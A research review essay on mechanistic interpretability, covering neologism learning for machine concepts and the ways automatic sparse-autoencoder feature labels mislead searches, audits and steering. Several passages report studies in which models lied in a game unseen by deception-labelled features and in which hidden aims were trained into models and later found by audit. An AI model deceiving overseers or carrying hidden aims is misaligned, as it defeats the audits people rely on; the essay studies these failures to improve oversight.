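*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* describes a rival conjecture, which it calls Explanatory Optimism. The strong form is that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of an intelligence in some "explanatory complexity class", given enough time, good explanations and tools such as external memory. The weak form replaces "everything" with "most". The idea resembles the computer science result that one general-purpose computer can simulate any other. The paper offers no argument that the conjecture is true and leaves the definition of the complexity class to future work.

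The two positions can both be right. A model could use distinctions for which people have no concept today, and people could still learn all of them. The positions conflict only if there are some distinctions people could not learn no matter what help they got, and neither paper has evidence about that.

### Teaching machine concepts through new words

If people can learn a machine's concepts, they could start by naming them. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that interpretability needs neologisms, or new words, to do this. They also use the letters M and H, but their H contains all human concepts, so M and H overlap and each contains concepts the other lacks. They expect even the shared concepts to differ on close inspection. For example, they would rather use the name sentiment_M for the concept behind the "sentiment neuron"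 that OpenAI researchers found, as a reminder that it may not match what people mean by sentiment.

They consider the objection that existing words are enough because a long description can always replace a new word. They grant that this may be true, but reply that we could hardly discuss buildings if we had to describe a house every time we mentioned one. A short word also combines with others, as in "houseboat". On this view, existing words can express the missing concepts, though inconveniently, so their position is closer to Explanatory Optimism than to the idea of permanently alien features.

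Hewitt and colleagues also dispute the objection that larger models will come to think more like people. They argue that models which exceed human performance will probably widen the gap between how models and people think. They accept that people need more than a name to understand a concept. A new concept has to be just beyond what the learner already knows, so they think champions had the best chance of learning AlphaZero's concepts.

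Their method adds one token to a language model's vocabulary and trains only that token's embedding, E. The rest of the model stays fixed. Each training example has a prompt x that contains the new word, a preferred response and a rejected one, and training looks for

the E that minimises the average of L(x, preferred response, rejected response)

where L is a loss that falls as the model comes to favour the preferred response. They tried three new words on Google's Gemma:

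| New word | What the training examples taught | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A replacement for "ensure" | Obeying a requested length, such as at least 600 words | Gemma never met the length requirements with the ordinary word and met them much more often with the new one |
| A word for diversity | Giving a different answer from earlier ones | Gemma varied its guesses much more in a number game |
| A word for "good" | Gemma's own ratings of its responses | Asking for "extremely good" responses gave an average rating of 3.8 out of 5, and asking for "extremely not good" ones gave 3.2 |

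In the number game, Gemma had to find a secret number from 1 to 9. Random guessing succeeds within ten tries 69% of the time. Gemma kept guessing 5 or 7, so without the new word it had only about a 20% chance of finding the number within 100 tries.

The words for length and diversity teach human concepts to a machine, and only the word for "good" teaches people a machine's concept. People could learn only a modest amount from it. When asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely not good", Gemma refused to give one, which fits its tendency to rate refusals lowest. This is useful to know about Gemma, but existing human concepts are enough to describe it.

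### Asking a model what its new word means

In a follow-up, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, asked the model to explain its new words. They trained words for seven simple concepts in Gemma 3 4B, then asked for synonyms and for answers to a twelve-item questionnaire. A stronger model condensed the answers into a description. To check it, they replaced the new word in the prompt with the description or synonym and measured

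share of gap closed = (new score − ordinary score) ÷ (training-data score − ordinary score)

A result of 100% means that the responses show the concept as strongly as the training examples do.

| Concept | New word | Long description | First synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long text | 36% | 39% | −1% |
| Short text | 105% | 110% | 36% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% |
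| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 23% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% |

For most of these concepts, a paragraph of ordinary English worked nearly as well as the new word, while a single synonym usually worked far worse. A labelling tool that allows only one word per feature could therefore make a concept look inexpressible when a longer description would capture it. But the researchers chose concepts that people already had, so the high scores don't show whether a description would work for a concept that people lack.

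Some of the synonyms looked wrong but worked. In an early experiment, Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for a word that stood for single-sentence answers. Asking for "a lack answer" cut its responses from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The word also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, where the median fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. They suggest that a model may not use a word as people do. But the behaviour behind "lack" is brevity, which is an ordinary human concept.

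The most unusual concept they taught was "more probable according to Gemini than a reference answer". People can define and compute this property, but couldn't reliably recognise it by reading. Gemma produced such responses 28% of the time with five examples in the prompt and 67% of the time with the new word. An alien feature might also be something we can measure precisely without ever learning to recognise it ourselves.

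Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, repeated the method on Mistral 7B. Their word for short answers closed 95.5% of the gap, and plain instructions closed 94.8%. For answers suited to children, plain instructions closed 85.7% and the trained word closed 69.2%. When they asked the model about the word for child-suited answers, it sometimes invented other words, such as "poornessily". Park and colleagues suspect that these were confused attempts to produce the trained word, so they may not name machine concepts.

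*Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a summary of the work by Hewitt and colleagues, says it is unknown when a model's account of its own concepts will be accurate. It suggests that concepts tied less closely to particular words may be harder for a model to describe accurately.

None of these studies tried a more direct test, which would start from a coherent feature that nobody can name. Researchers could train a new word on pairs of responses, one with the feature amplified and one without, and then see whether people who practise with the word learn to predict what it does. If they do, the feature has become a human concept.

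### Whether discrete features are the right unit

The discussion so far assumes that a model's knowledge comes in separate features. Under the strong feature hypothesis, a network represents everything as directions, each with one simple meaning, so a large enough catalogue of features would describe the model completely. This combines a claim about how the network stores information with a claim about what each direction means, and either could be false while the other is true. For example, a program that repeats a step several times needs a counter, which a network could store as a single direction even though it corresponds to nothing in the text.

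*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) finds good evidence that networks represent some features as directions, but also several counterexamples to the claim that they represent all features that way. It adds that evidence for one feature doesn't apply to others, so researchers would have to test each feature separately.

Curved structures are one kind of counterexample. *Xeno-Interpretability* cites a study that found language models arranging the days of the week in a circle. If Monday is at the top and the other days follow at equal distances, the height of each day is:

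| Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 0.62 |

Someone who looked only at the vertical direction would find a feature that fires strongly on Monday, less strongly on Tuesday and Sunday, and not at all on the other days, which matches no ordinary concept. The vertical and horizontal directions together represent the day of the week. A feature can therefore seem unfamiliar because it is only one part of how a model represents a familiar concept.

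*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar problem with how a language model represents the average of a bell-shaped distribution. The representation is curved, so no single direction is valid across its whole range. However, a family of linear probes, each covering a small stretch, describes it very well.

Peng and colleagues, in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, defend discrete features against such findings. They argue that if features are the basic units, it should be possible to rebuild the curved structures from them. They identified twelve month-related features in an SAE with about 131,000 latents, and found that small sets of features like these could produce curved structures. They used only how strongly the features fired, not their directions, so the curves came from which features tend to fire together. On this view, the circle is a pattern among ordinary features,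 and a catalogue of features could still be complete.

Both sides agree that some patterns are visible only across several features. *Xeno-Interpretability* allows for this, since its definition covers curved surfaces and patterns spread over many layers as well as single directions. A search that examines one latent at a time could miss an alien structure of that kind.

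## What goes wrong when every feature gets a label

A tool that labels every feature will mislabel some of them, even if human concepts could describe them all. People use labels to find features, audit models, choose which features to amplify or suppress, and gather evidence about how models think. A wrong label causes a different problem in each of these uses.

### Searching by label

Nobody can read through tens of thousands of features, so people search the labels. *ConceptViz* (2025) describes a system that converts the user's query and every feature's description into vectors, then looks for the descriptions closest to the query. This step does not use the features' activations. Feature C fired on text inside a long bracket, but one model described it as "legal text". A search for brackets would not find it under that label, and because it has a label, it would not appear in a list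 of unlabelled features.

A search can also find a feature that has a sensible label but fires on only some of the relevant texts. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had GPT-4.1-mini read texts that activated a latent and write ten similar ones, without seeing a description of the latent. They measured how many of the new texts activated it. Among 1,347 latents whose descriptions scored at least 0.9 on the usual prediction test, 82 (6%) fired on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 fired on a fifth or fewer. Poor imitation by GPT-4.1-mini doesn't explain these failures, because people judged 79% of the new texts that failed to activate a latent to be indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of those that did activate it.

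Such gaps matter most when people are looking for dangerous behaviour. In *The Secret Agenda* (2025), language models lied in a game, but most features with labels about deception were inactive in most examples of this lying.

Labels can also be too broad. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the example of a latent that fires on "Tom" only after "Hello". If "Tom" appears in the probe set only after "Hello", the description will probably omit "Hello" and still get a perfect score. In an informal check of some latents, about half of the descriptions were almost exactly right and the rest were too broad to varying degrees.

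### The same sentence in two alphabets

The texts behind an automatic label may be mainly in one language. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested whether the labels hold in others. Serbian is useful for this because people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and software can convert one to the other without changing a word. The test had four steps:

1. Take 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian, with the Serbian in both alphabets, and write a paraphrase of each.
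2. Run them through Gemma 3 27B and record which SAE latents are active at the last token.
3. Keep the latents that fire on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase of a sentence, and whose Neuronpedia label describes a topic or meaning.
4. Count how often these latents fail to fire on other versions of the same sentence.

The table gives the share of cases in which a latent failed to fire.

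| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, the latents missed Serbian 30.1% of the time on average across its two alphabets, about four times as often as they missed reworded English. They also missed Cyrillic 1.35 times as often as Latin, although the sentences were otherwise identical. That ratio was almost the same whether Claude Sonnet or Gemini wrote the labels. Karne suggests that the latents work best on the forms of text that were most common in training. English makes up over 40% of web pages and Serbian less than 0.3%.

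The gap between English and Serbian is probably smaller than it looks. Karne chose latents that had already fired on English and Russian, which favours those languages, and describes the cross-language figures as upper bounds. The comparison between alphabets doesn't have this problem. Karne also measured only the last token, so some latents counted as not firing on a sentence may have fired earlier in it.

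Karne then checked 60 of the misses by hand. In 92% of cases, the label at least partly described the latent's strongest examples, but the missed sentence contained the labelled concept in only 58%. One latent labelled "policy and government" fired on a sentence about spending money on flood-proof houses and crops in every version except the Cyrillic one. So many of these labels were incomplete even in English, because something other than the labelled concept had activated the latent.

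### Audits that seem complete

Suppose an auditor receives 16,000 labelled features, tests the 50 whose labels mention deception or secrecy, finds nothing alarming, and reports having screened all 16,000. If 3,200 of the labels are wrong, the screening covered at most 12,800 features, and the auditor can't tell from the list which ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of using interpretability for safety. Leaving features unlabelled makes the gap visible, as in Dreyer and colleagues' audits, which list the neurons that match neither the valid nor the spurious concepts.

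An audit can also miss whatever the features themselves leave out. In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, Wu and Che (2026) train one dictionary on several models and describe its features once. To audit a new model, they reconstruct its activations from those features, then train a second dictionary on what is left over. The shared features left 31% to 53% of the variance in activations unexplained in the models used to train the first dictionary, but 59% in a new Mistral model and 73% in a new Qwen model.

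The leftover can matter. Wu and Che trained hidden aims into the new models, such as promoting a fictional brand of dessert. In all six test runs, the top-ranked latent in the second dictionary matched the planted aim. A dessert brand is an ordinary concept, so an audit can miss something important even when it would be easy to name. Wu and Che treat automatically generated names as hypotheses and test them with new examples and interventions.

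### The coffee feature that fired on coffins

If a feature's label is wrong, amplifying or suppressing the feature because of that label can change the model in unintended ways. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tried to repeat Templeton and colleagues' main results on Llama 3.1 8B, using public SAEs with about 32,000 latents in each of 32 layers. OpenAI's o4-mini had written the feature descriptions.

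The basic method worked. A latent in layer 18 with the description "mentions of coffee and related terms" fired on text about coffee in English, German and Japanese. Amplifying it changed the model's stated favourite drink from a margarita to coffee. A latent for regret and sadness also behaved as described.

Latent 30028 in layer 29 had the label "references to coffee", but it fired on the token "coff", which also begins "coffin". The researchers suppressed it while the model completed a sentence about people lowering something at a funeral. The normal model wrote about a coffin, whereas the altered one used words such as "casket", so it expressed the same idea without the word. Someone who relied on the label and suppressed the latent to make the model talk less about coffee would have unknowingly changed how it writes about funerals.

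Ronge and colleagues found several other mismatches:

- A latent described as "Morocco" fired on the letters "mor" in words such as "morsel" and "morals".
- A latent described as exposure to hazards or influential experiences also fired on exposure in photography, and suppressing it removed the word there too.
- A latent described as mentions of climate change was active on 96.67% of all tokens.
- Three latents in different layers had the same description, "references to coffee", but fired on different words and had different effects.

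They also tested five coffee-related latents from one layer. For each, they chose ten terms that suited its description, such as "WiFi" for café culture. If the descriptions distinguished the latents, each latent should have responded more strongly than the others to its own terms. That happened for only two of the five.

Ronge and colleagues stress that these are examples, not estimates of how common such errors are. They argue that even a few easily found failures are a concern if people want to use the method for safety.

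### Accurate labels with unexpected effects

Even an accurate label may not predict what happens when someone changes the feature, because the label describes the inputs that activate the feature, not its effect on the output. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) measured the two separately and found that features whose activations matched a concept were relatively ineffective at steering a model towards it, while features whose effect on the output matched it worked much better.

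In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) studied a latent labeled "AI self-disclaimer" in a small Qwen model. The model normally gave such disclaimers in 87.5% of its answers to questions about its identity. Strongly amplifying the latent reduced this to zero, although one might expect an increase from the label. At half that strength, the model sometimes answered in the voice of a contemplative philosopher instead, although most of those answers were not fully coherent.

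They also suppressed three latents with labels about philosophy, AI disclaimers and wonder. Suppressing any one of them left recipes and instructions for changing a tyre intact, but suppressing all three made the model write sentences with placeholders where the content should have been. Nobody would expect trouble with recipes from any of the three labels. A strict test found such placeholders in 7 of 72 texts, compared with 6 of 2,400 when random directions distorted the activations by the same amount.

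Unintended effects are common in other settings too. In *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025), steering changed the wrong parts of medical reports more often than the intended ones. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) found that simple statistics about a feature can partly predict these effects, but the useful statistics differ from model to model. So researchers need to test a feature's effects before relying on it, even if its label has passed a check on new texts.

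### Counting labels as evidence

A rule that assigns each feature its closest human concept would label every feature, even in a network with random weights. Labeling every feature therefore doesn't show that a model's features correspond to human concepts.

Counting only labels with good scores is of limited help. Heap and colleagues found that latents from random networks can score about as well as latents from trained ones. Larger dictionaries also produce more matches by chance. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by subtracting the score of an untrained SAE of the same size. If the trained SAE scored 0.60 and the untrained one 0.45, only the difference of 0.15 would count.

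Another test used pairs of images made to differ in one attribute, such as a bird with a plain or a striped belly, to check whether the latents matched to that attribute switched on or off as they should. Larger dictionaries matched more of the human annotations but tended to do worse on this test. A researcher who looked only at the matches could conclude that a larger dictionary was closer to human concepts even when its latents detected those concepts less reliably.

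### What a check would catch

Suppose that 3,200 of 16,000 features have no good label, so labeling every feature makes 20% of the labels wrong. Suppose also that a check correctly flags 80% of these features, which is 2,560, and wrongly flags 10% of the other 12,800, which is 1,280. Two thirds of its 3,840 flags are then right. If the flagged features are left unlabeled, 640 of the remaining 12,160 labels are wrong, or about 5%.

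The table adds a stricter check that catches 95% of the features without a good label but refuses 30% of the rest.

| | Labels kept | Wrong labels among them | Good labels refused | Features flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 16,000 | 3,200 (20%) | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate check | 12,160 | 640 (5%) | 1,280 | 3,840 |
| Strict check | 9,120 | 160 (2%) | 3,840 | 6,880 |

The strict check removes 480 more wrong labels than the moderate one, but also 2,560 more good ones. Under Chow's rule, the strict check is better than the moderate one only if a wrong label is more than about six times as bad as a blank. The moderate check is better than none if a wrong label is more than one and a half times as bad.

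Someone may also have to review the flagged features. Kim and colleagues note that earlier SAE studies typically inspected about a hundred features by hand. If each feature took five minutes, an expert would need 320 hours, or eight working weeks, to review 3,840 features, compared with 1,333 hours for all 16,000.

A check of this kind would not find alien features by itself. Suppose only ten of the 16,000 features are alien. Even if all ten were among the 3,840 flagged features, an expert who reviewed a random hundred of those would have only about a 23% chance of seeing one. Testing for coherence would remove some of the noise, but most of the 1,280 features with good labels would pass, as would features whose ordinary name was merely missing from the list. The expert would still have to look for better names for over a thousand features to isolate at most ten alien ones. The check would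 also miss any alien feature with a plausible label.

### When a rough label is enough

Labels can be useful for many purposes even when some are wrong. Templeton and colleagues mostly searched for features by giving the model a relevant prompt and looking at which features fired most strongly. The labels then helped them see what each feature might represent, like a "variable name" in a computer program. A wrong label does little harm here, because the researchers have already found the feature and can read its examples. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) uses labels only as short reading aids for its tables, not as definitive names.

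Combining many features can also make up for poor individual labels. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* calls its labels "fine-grained and imprecise", yet uses them to search collections of documents. The search worked badly when it relied on very few features and better when it combined more. Merging its results with those of another search method worked better than either method alone.

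Some checks also take little effort. *BehaviorBox* (2025) used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to check whether a feature's examples belonged together and, if so, to propose a label. In a second round, the model could keep the label, replace it or reject the feature. The researchers corrected slightly inaccurate labels by hand and discarded features they could not label properly.

How strict a check should be therefore depends on what people will do with the labels.

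| Use | What a wrong label costs | Suitable check |
|---|---|---|
| Browsing for ideas | A few minutes spent reading examples | Show the match score |
| Searching documents with many features | Somewhat worse results | Test the search as a whole |
| Looking for a dangerous feature | The feature goes unnoticed | Search by activation as well as by label, in several languages |
| Auditing a model before release | False reassurance | Strict cut-off, with the number of unlabelled features reported |
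| Steering a model | Unplanned changes in behaviour | Test the effect on the intended output and on unrelated tasks |
| Claiming that a model uses human concepts | A false conclusion | Strict cut-off and a comparison with random networks |

One catalogue could serve all these uses if it kept every label with its score on new inputs and the result of the check. Someone browsing could read the rejected labels as guesses, while an auditor could hide them and count the features left without a label.
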